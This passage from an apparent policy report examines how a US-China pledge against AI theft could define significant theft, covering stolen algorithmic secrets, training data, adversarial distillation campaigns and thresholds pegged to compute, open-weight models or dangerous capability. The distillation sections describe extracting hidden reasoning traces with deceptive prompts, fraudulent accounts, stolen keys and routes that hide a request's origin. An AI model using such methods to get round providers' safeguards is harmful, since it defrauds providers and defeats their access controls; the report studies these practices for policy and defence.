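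This shelf life was unusually short for two reasons. The RAND study describes reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, and once o1 was on sale everyone knew that they worked. A rival could also have learned from reasoning traces obtained through queries, which is a form of distillation. A training trick that leaves no visible sign in the finished model could stay secret far longer.

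The value of the theft also depends on its date. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before September 2024, and a thief who took it early in that period would have gained those months too. After R1's release, the same theft would have been worth very little to anyone, because DeepSeek published a paper describing how it had trained the model.

### One kilobyte out of ten

The only explicit numerical threshold for the theft of secrets seems to be in a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. The supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), grades companies by the kinds of attacker they can resist. To count as secure against a given attacker, a company must have a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of its most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month. For weights, it must have a 95% chance of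 stopping the attacker from stealing a frontier model in under two months.

A kilobyte of plain text is about 160 words, so the limit is roughly one long paragraph out of three or four pages. Dean assumes a weights file of about 2 terabytes and says that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth, but those figures give a factor of about two billion.

One strength of the threshold is that it excludes the vast majority of a company's files, which would be of little use to a rival. Another is that both time limits make some allowance for information losing value as it ages. Weights that take more than two months to copy will be partly out of date by the time the thief has them all.

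It works less well as a test for a pledge, which Dean did not design it for. Someone has to rank the information by usefulness, and Dean does not say who. Realistically, only the company's own researchers could do it. If they ranked it after a theft, the victim would be deciding whether the theft was significant while already knowing what the thief took.

The company could instead draw up its ranking every month and give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the list, but the company could later use it to prove that nobody had changed the list. That solves the problem of timing, but a verifier would still have to read the list to compare it with what was stolen. The list would be the most valuable few pages the company owned, so no government would let a rival's officials see it, and even a neutral verifier would become an obvious target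 for spies.

A ranking made in good faith could also be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in small tests. The best idea of the month might therefore be left out of the top 10 kilobytes because nobody has yet tried it in a large model.

Measuring secrets by length also causes problems. If the most valuable secret is a single sentence, a thief can take it and stay well under a kilobyte. A thief who takes 900 bytes every month never reaches the threshold. Some 10 kilobytes will always rank as the most valuable, even after a month in which the company learned nothing important. The one-month window also excludes a method the company found six weeks ago, which may still be valuable. The method behind o1 kept its value for at least four months.

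A threshold in months would avoid most of these problems. Developers can measure *m* by training small models with and without a method, as Gundlach and colleagues did. The victim could then tell a panel the measured saving without describing the method. However, the panel would have to take the experiment partly on trust, and a small test might understate the gain for a thief with large data centres.

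### Two thefts that came to light

The best-known loss of algorithmic secrets is the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI did not alert the FBI and that the hacker was not thought to have ties to a foreign government.

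If that is right, the theft would not have breached a no-theft pledge. If a state had been behind it, nobody outside OpenAI could have said whether it was significant. A few messages from such a forum would easily exceed a kilobyte, but their value depends on what the employees were discussing, which OpenAI has not published. Whatever the hacker learned has probably lost most of its value, because AI methods have changed a lot in three years.

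More is known about what Linwei Ding took from Google. The January verdict covered seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes the material as thousands of pages of confidential information, including chip blueprints, about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models.

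Much of this was not an algorithmic secret in RAND's sense, because the definition excludes chip designs. It does include software that divides a training run among thousands of chips, but Google presumably wrote much of that software for its own chips, which would make it harder to use elsewhere.

On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

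By a gain test, the theft was probably minor. Ding's start-up in China, Zhisuan, was at an early stage and is unlikely to have had the means to build anything like Google's data centres. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), but this is not decisive because a gain test looks at what the holder *could* do. The judge's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

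The US government reached a different conclusion. On October 19, it sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026) under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which targets "significant theft" of trade secrets. Beijing objected strongly (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). If a no-theft pledge had been in force without defining "significant", the two governments could have argued over whether this theft released the United States from its promise, even though a US court had found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state.

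### When learning a secret is not theft

A rival that works out a method independently has not stolen it. US trade-secret law allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, and a pledge between states could hardly be stricter. Developers read the same public papers and try to solve the same problems, so two of them will sometimes find the same answer within months of each other.

Theft of a method is harder to prove than theft of a model. Two companies would never arrive at the same billions of learned numbers by chance, so a matching weights file is good evidence of copying. A matching method is much weaker evidence, because two companies could develop it independently. A loss should therefore count as theft only if the victim can show how the secret got out, for example through copied files or a paid informant. A rival's later use of the method would not be enough.

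Independent discovery also limits how significant a proven theft can be, because it helps determine *s*. If the thief's own researchers were two months from the same result, the theft saved at most two months, however large *m* was.

Job changes set a similar limit. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees at leading American companies had fairly broad access to algorithmic secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. A pledge could hardly forbid them to change employers, so it makes sense to count ordinary hiring as part of what would have happened anyway. If a rival would soon have hired someone who knew the method, *s* is short.

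A state could abuse that exception by recruiting researchers to question them about a former employer's methods. A rule based on copied files would miss this, since the researchers could answer from memory. The pledge could instead forbid a state to ask or pay for specific information that it knows another company is keeping secret, whether it comes from a file or from memory. A company could still hire an experienced engineer and benefit from their general skill, but a government that paid the same engineer to write out a former employer's training recipe would be in breach.

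## Training data and distilled capability

A training recipe is of little use without data to train on. A thief can steal a developer's data, or make a substitute by sending questions to the developer's model and training another model on the answers.

### Data taken directly

The value of a stolen dataset depends on how long the thief would have needed to get equally good data another way. By this measure, raw web text is worth little. A cleaned and sorted copy would save the thief some work, but most of that extra value lies in the cleaning method, which is an algorithmic secret.

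Expert-written examples and human ratings of a model's answers are harder to replace. The ratings probably become outdated faster than the examples, because many compare answers from a model the developer has since retired.

Training environments may be the hardest to replace. An environment is a practice task with an automatic check, such as a faulty software project with tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. A model can attempt the task thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed, so it can find solutions that no expert wrote down. An environment stays useful until models solve its tasks so reliably that they learn nothing more from it. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that finding good tasks, especially ones with carefully designed environments,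 is now often the hardest part of preparing training examples.

A developer can still buy or make all of these things, so the theft mainly saves time. Suppose a thief could have commissioned an equally good set of environments in four months but needs one month to fit the stolen set into its own training. The theft then saves it at most 4 − 1 = 3 months.

Analysts disagree about how long commissioning takes in China. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, describes China's suppliers of expert data and environments as underdeveloped compared with American ones. If so, stolen data and environments are worth more to Chinese developers. But Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects Chinese suppliers to meet any demand that appears, because the business has low margins and is easy to enter.

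The largest known theft of training data is probably the breach at Mercor in early April 2026, when hackers took about four terabytes. Toner told the Senate two weeks later that much of it could likely be used to train advanced models, but did not link it to any rival's model. The amount of data taken is a poor measure of its value, since recordings and images take up far more space than text. To apply a gain test, a panel would need to know which datasets the hackers got and how soon the eventual user could have obtained similar ones.

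Mercor supplies training data to several leading developers, so a single breach there could expose data from more than one of them. The thief might also learn what those developers are trying to teach their next models, which would be useful even without training on the data.

### How distillation works

Distillation gives a developer similar data without a break-in. The developer collects many tasks, such as maths problems or programming faults, and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest, much as models first learn to predict web text. The student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would, including on similar tasks that were not in the set.

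Google researchers developed the original distillation technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition models. It trained the student model on the teacher model's probabilities, which commercial services generally do not reveal. Lambert therefore thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what companies now call distillation (Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, 2026). Developers also use strong models to clean data they already have and to grade a student's attempts at tasks that are hard to check automatically. CNAS gives the example of converting a whole program into another programming language, where only a capable grader could tell whether every feature still works.

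The most valuable outputs are *reasoning traces*, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. A student model trained on the calculation of a train's arrival time can learn a method for other trains, but it can learn little from the answer alone. American companies often hide these traces to prevent rivals from training on them, but users have sometimes extracted them with deceptive prompts.

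*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much training on reasoning traces helps a student model. Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on outputs from commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before this training, the student got 0.8% of problems right on a test of school-level maths. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.4%, while training on reasoning traces raised it to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Some of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, since a score below 1% suggests that the student often failed to do so.

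On a harder maths test, training on final answers alone raised the student model's score from 1% to 11%, and training on full reasoning traces raised it to between 12% and 16%. The student may have been too small to follow the harder reasoning. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped, but less than training on full traces, so a company that shows customers only a summary limits distillation but doesn't prevent it.

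Providers can also alter the reasoning traces they show. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that student models learned less from rewritten traces, even when the students were already fairly capable. Asking the teacher model for less useful reasoning was much less effective, leaving students within 3% of the accuracy they reached with normal traces.

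Distillation still cannot copy a whole model, as Toner told the Senate. One reason is that the student model learns only from the tasks somebody thought to send the original. Another is that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Lambert points out that producing those attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them.

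### How much capability reaches the student

DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model R1 into several smaller models based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, which provides a good public measurement of distilled capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the models' scores on AIME (a maths competition), MATH (competition-style problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are the learned numbers a model uses for each fragment of text.

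| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student models already had considerable ability before distillation, so these scores do not measure transfer alone. But they show that some skills survive in a small model much better than others. The student with 7 billion active parameters scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers targeted, particularly at recalling facts.

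Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can let a developer get close to the frontier across a broad range of skills with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. By the formula for algorithmic secrets, cutting compute threefold saves about five months for a developer whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

That overstates the gain from adversarial distillation, because a developer can also use a free open-weight model as the teacher. If a free teacher would have made training 2.5 times as efficient, a better closed teacher that triples the efficiency adds only a factor of 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2, which is worth a little under a month. The 2.5 is only an illustration, but free teachers may be nearly as useful as closed ones. Lambert reports that teams building fully open models have struggled to use the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model is often the best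 teacher.

Two recent experiments with *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps, come closer to the comparison a gain test needs. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model with 9 billion parameters could consult a stronger model, the adviser, while it practised. It later scored 59.8 without help. A version that learned only from its own successes scored 52.1, so the adviser added 7.7 points. A version that imitated the adviser's responses scored 55.4. On one outside test, the student that practised with the adviser came within 0.3 points of a larger model of the same generation.

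In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a weak open-weight agent, without training it, the same written instructions that a strong commercial agent used. The weak agent passed 31% of the tasks and the strong one 80%. When the researchers adapted the instructions after observing the strong agent, weak agents closed more than 80% of the gap. In one comparison, instructions adapted using those observations produced a pass rate of 71%, against 43% for instructions adapted without them.

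The researchers needed to see the strong agent work on only one example of each of 20 kinds of task. A thief could therefore copy a narrow skill with very few requests, though this would not make the thief's model better in general.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A second disclosure in June attributed 28.8 million more exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, compiles these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to its October report *Minding the Gap*, and warns that they are the provider's allegations, not independently verified counts.

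The amount of text involved depends on the length of the exchanges as well as their number. Models process text in fragments called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3% of a ten-trillion-token collection of the kind developers use in the main stage of training.

It is large compared with the examples they use afterwards. According to CNAS, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of such examples for R1. Lambert says Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's model, used 20 billion. He also thinks the exchanges with Claude were much longer, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each.

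| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 billion | 288 to 720 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. MiniMax and Alibaba would have had more than that on either assumption, while DeepSeek would have had less. Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model.

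Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further distillation cases and covers activity up to August. Only one of these cases involved Anthropic's strongest class of models. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives a figure of 151 million queries for Alibaba alone.

The US government made its broadest accusation on September 8, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

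China responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that Washington has turned ordinary engineering into a security threat, and calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique". DeepSeek had not publicly answered the allegations by late April, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

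### Core strategy or useful supplement

Toner thinks that distillation helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. The three agencies disagree, mostly because of the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS adds that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for firms in such a competitive market to put this much effort into something that did not benefit them. This is good evidence that distillation is worth what it costs, but it may cost quite little compared with a developer's other expenses.

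Some of the agencies' details are also hard to accept as written. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1, though they may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert had argued in August that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3.

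Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones in test scores. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, relies on this pattern in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. It thinks a repeated cycle of distillation and release explains such a steady lag better than independent work does. Epoch AI instead attributes the lag to the gap in compute between the two countries, which hasn't changed much either.

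The scores SCSP presents don't clearly support either side. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. The lead grew during a year when the distillation campaigns were running, which is odd if distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, though it might have grown even more without them. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

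The most useful evidence shows what happens when access gets harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in November, said that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but new American limits on overseas computing threatened to delay it further.

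If that account is right, losing access to American models delayed Z.ai by about a month and may also have made the finished model weaker. By comparison, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This evidence covers only two companies and comes from anonymous sources, but it supports Toner's view that distillation is a real help to Chinese developers but not the main source of their progress. Xu likewise expects an end to distillation to be a temporary setback, worst for the independent developers.

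### Whether it is theft

One argument against calling distillation theft is that the customer usually pays for the answers, and the company still has its model afterwards. US trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, and it is hard to call an answer secret when the company would sell it to almost anyone. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers worried for years about the same contract terms, and that no company took action against the small developers.

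The accusations, however, involve much more than breaking a contract. According to Just Security, OpenAI says DeepSeek employees developed ways around its access restrictions by sending requests through third parties that hid their origin. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some operators used stolen credit cards and access keys. Someone who pays with a stolen card has not paid for the answers. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud and may break US computer-crime law.

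Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, would punish the fraud but not ban distillation itself. A ban would be unenforceable because every AI developer uses distillation and anyone who receives a model's answers can use them as training data.

Trade-secret law might also cover some of the outputs. It counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. Toner suggests that distillation could qualify where it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. The argument seems strongest for hidden reasoning traces, because the company does not sell them and tries to keep customers from seeing them. It is still an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets at all.

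If a pledge adopted the fraud argument and counted breaking a provider's access rules as theft, an American company could expand the pledge by rewriting its terms of service. Anthropic, for example, bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so any such company that uses Claude has to get around the rules. A start-up in Hangzhou would then cause an international incident by doing something that would only be a breach of contract for a start-up in Texas. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only distillation for a foreign adversary of the United States.

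A fairer clause would ignore the provider's list of permitted customers. It could forbid states from obtaining training material, or knowingly helping companies obtain it, by using stolen credentials or extracting reasoning that the provider hides. Buying ordinary answers under a false name would remain a matter for the courts.

The state would also have to be involved. The three agencies say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness alone would not breach a promise like the one from 2015, which covered theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports. CNAS cites a congressional finding that some resellers of access to American models send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which have ties to the state. But the use of these networks is weak evidence that the government supports what the resellers do.

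### What Washington has done about it

The White House set out its policy on April 23, 2026, in a memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The White House promised to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American companies, help them improve their defences, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memo imposed no penalties. Kratsios wrote that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

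US Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 15. The bill would direct the government to identify organisations that use "improper query-and-copy techniques" and sanction them through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. CNAS still described it as a proposal in June.

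The administration has been slower to punish anyone. In June, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the White House had held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China. On July 21, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". The next day, Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform for copying Anthropic's Fable model undetected.

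By mid-October, the government had still not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The government could use the 2022 sanctions act, but the act requires a theft of trade secrets, and whether distillation counts as one is legally unsettled.

The United States has described distillation as theft for most of a year while continuing to negotiate with China. It has responded with public accusations, better defences and threats, as a wronged state might respond to a breach that was not significant enough to end a pledge. But this response may only reflect how much else the two countries have at stake, including trade.

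### Volume, deception or gain

A volume test would count exchanges or tokens and treat a campaign as significant if the count passed some threshold. The provider can count quickly, and the test would distinguish DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from MiniMax's 13 million. But a developer can spread its requests over several providers, and resellers mix them with ordinary customers' requests, so the count may be too low or too high. Lyu and colleagues found in experiments that a thief can copy a narrow skill with hardly any requests, while a developer that cleans data with a model may use a great many tokens to get a few good examples.

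Volume also ignores quality. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make the student worse.

A deception test would be based on fake identities, stolen keys and hidden routes. These help to establish that a theft took place and who was behind it, but they are almost no help in measuring its effect. For example, a graduate student with one false account and a company with 25,000 both deceive the provider.

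The remaining measure is how much distillation improves the student model. A pledge ought to measure this, but it is the hardest to observe. The direct way to measure it would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model, and that outsiders have neither the Chinese developer's original model nor its data.

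A smaller version of this test might be good enough. If the provider has records of the suspicious exchanges, a neutral panel could train a small open-weight model on them and a second copy on the best freely available model's answers to the same questions. The difference between the two copies would show roughly what the closed model's answers added. The test would miss other uses of the closed model, such as grading, and a small model might not learn what a large one could, but the result would still be better evidence than a count of accounts.

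The head start also lasts only until an open-weight model that is equally good can serve as a free teacher. If the developer needs two months to collect answers and train on them, and open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, distillation gives it a head start of at most one month in general ability. In cybersecurity, where the gap is about six and a half months, the limit would be four and a half months, which is above a three-month threshold. The provider's safeguards would block many of the most useful requests in that field, so the real gain would probably be smaller. But both limits are too low if distillation is part of the reason open-weight models are so close behind.

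Unlike someone with a stolen file, a distiller can also renew its gain as the student model's skills become outdated, using each new release for as long as it has access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A panel should therefore judge a campaign by what it adds over a year, including any later campaigns by the same distiller, because a series of one-month gains could keep the distiller permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

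## Thresholds pegged to the frontier

Estimating how much of a head start a theft provides takes time, good data and some agreement about what would have happened without it. Two governments in the middle of a dispute may have none of these. They could avoid most of this work by agreeing in advance which models matter enough that stealing one counts as significant. Because an AI model loses its value far faster than 8 kilograms of plutonium, they would need a *pegged threshold*, which moves as the best models improve.

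Governments and AI companies have already set similar thresholds for export controls, security rules and safety policies. They base them on an amount of training compute, the best open-weight model, a number of months behind the leader, or a level of dangerous capability. Thresholds based on compute or dangerous capability stay fixed until someone rewrites them, while those based on the best open-weight model or the leader's position can move with any major release.

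### A fixed amount of compute

California's SB 53 treats a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. A pledge could use the same threshold, so that stealing the weights of any such model would count as significant.

A threshold based on training compute is appealing because it is simple. Developers set a compute budget before they start training, so they know early which side of the line a model will fall on. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, also used 10²⁶ operations in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule usually called the Diffusion Rule. The bureau considered training compute a reasonable stand-in for a model's performance. It chose 10²⁶ because companies already stored models trained with less compute all over the world, foreign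 suppliers offered such models too, and it expected the next generation to be considerably more dangerous.

A fixed compute threshold soon covers too many models. The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for such models, assuming that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

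The line also misses models that it should include, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given result. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10²⁶-operation model from January 2025 with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If it falls tenfold a year, the developer would need a tenth of that. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would put one of the best models of August 2025 below California's line. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a 10²⁵ limit for American law, combined with a test of the developer's revenue or research spending. It acknowledged that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

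Distillation can also make a compute count misleading, because a student model gets much of its ability from a teacher model's training. Under the Diffusion Rule, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's count. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training the teacher. A student trained with 10²⁵ operations on the outputs of a closed 2 × 10²⁶-operation model would therefore count as at least 2.1 × 10²⁶. A pledge with a compute threshold would need the same provision, because companies distil their largest models into ones that are cheaper to run, and a thief might steal one of those instead.

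### The best model anyone can download

The Diffusion Rule created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies generally needed a licence to send them abroad. But the rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The bureau reasoned that someone who wanted to use AI against the United States would have no incentive to obtain a closed model weaker than one they could download.

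Under the legal text, officials would first identify the most capable open-weight model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. They would then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than this threshold. To give exporters certainty, the threshold could not fall when training methods improved.

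Officials would therefore never have had to test the closed model, but they would have misjudged companies with efficient secret methods. Suppose that matching the best open-weight model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations with published methods, and that a company whose secret methods are three times as efficient trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶. The rule would have exempted this model, even though it is as good as one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations by published methods and much better than any open-weight model. This is a serious flaw for a pledge, because such a model would be especially valuable to steal.

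The exemption was never really tested in practice. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption would probably have made no difference at first. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and the Commerce Department dropped enforcement that month.

The EU has a simpler threshold. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and companies that sign its safety chapter promise to protect their models against theft. The code exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. Because this compares capabilities directly, a company's secret methods do not distort the result. But the exemption does not specify how to compare a closed model that is worse than a downloadable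 one at most things and better at hacking.

An open-weight peg comes closest to a gain test, since it compares the stolen model with what the thief could have had for free. A bare comparison is stricter than a three-month threshold, though, because it would count the theft of a model only slightly better than the best free one. A pledge would need to add a margin. The peg also depends on developers continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, the threshold would stay fixed and more and more old models would be above it. That would be the right result as long as thieves had no other way to catch up.

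### A number of months behind the leader

A pledge could instead count a theft as significant if the stolen model is less than, say, six months behind the best in the world. The Diffusion Rule used this kind of peg for chips. It capped how much computing power approved data-centre companies could install in most countries. The bureau set the cap about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The cap rose eightfold, from 633 million units of processing performance for each company in each country in early 2025 to just over 5 billion in 2027.

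Publishing these figures in advance let companies know what to expect for three years, but it required a forecast. A schedule of expected AI capabilities written in early 2025 would have missed the jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. Negotiators could avoid forecasting by counting back from whichever model is best on the day of the theft.

The number of months a stolen model trails the leader is a poor measure of what the thief gains. If open-weight models trail the leader by three months, a stolen model five months behind the leader gives no head start, yet a rule with a six-month threshold would count the theft as significant. If open-weight models fell 12 months behind, a stolen model seven months behind the leader could give a head start of 12 − 7 − 1 = 4 months, allowing a month for setup, but the same rule would treat the theft as minor.

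Negotiators would also have to keep adjusting the number of months as the pace of progress changes, which defeats much of the purpose of a peg. If the leader starts to improve twice as fast, six months covers as much progress as a year did before.

### A level of dangerous capability

AI companies' safety frameworks list dangerous abilities that should trigger stronger protection. If a pledge used these abilities as its threshold, stealing a model with one of them would count as significant, regardless of the model's age or how it ranks against other models.

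Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on December 2. It recommends these protections against the theft of weights:

| What the model can do | Recommended protection |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
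| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Probably about RAND's Security Level 4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Probably about RAND's Security Level 4 |

Level 4, the second highest of RAND's five security levels, should stop most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. It would also base the necessary security on the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers under such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. A no-theft pledge could be part of such a regime, but would not be enough to create one.

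OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with a High capability, and also during development for one with a Critical capability. The Critical level suits a pledge better because a thief can steal a model long before its release.

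OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

These levels do not depend on which developer leads or which models are freely available. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so a dangerous capability never becomes acceptable just because other models have it too. That makes sense in a safety policy, but in a pledge it would mean that the theft of a model no more dangerous than a freely available one could still release the victim from its promise.

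Companies can also rewrite their danger levels. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and revised the one for new weapons in May. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had neared the Critical level. Each change may have been made for good reasons, but a pledge would need its own text that no company could amend.

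It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a given level. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its current threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in a document dated one day earlier, the company did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

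Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a company and the other about a model. If someone had stolen Mythos 5.2 that week, the thief's government could have cited the statement about the model, and the American government could have cited the one about the company. A pledge should set danger levels for individual models, because a thief steals a particular model's file.

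### When a theft moves the line

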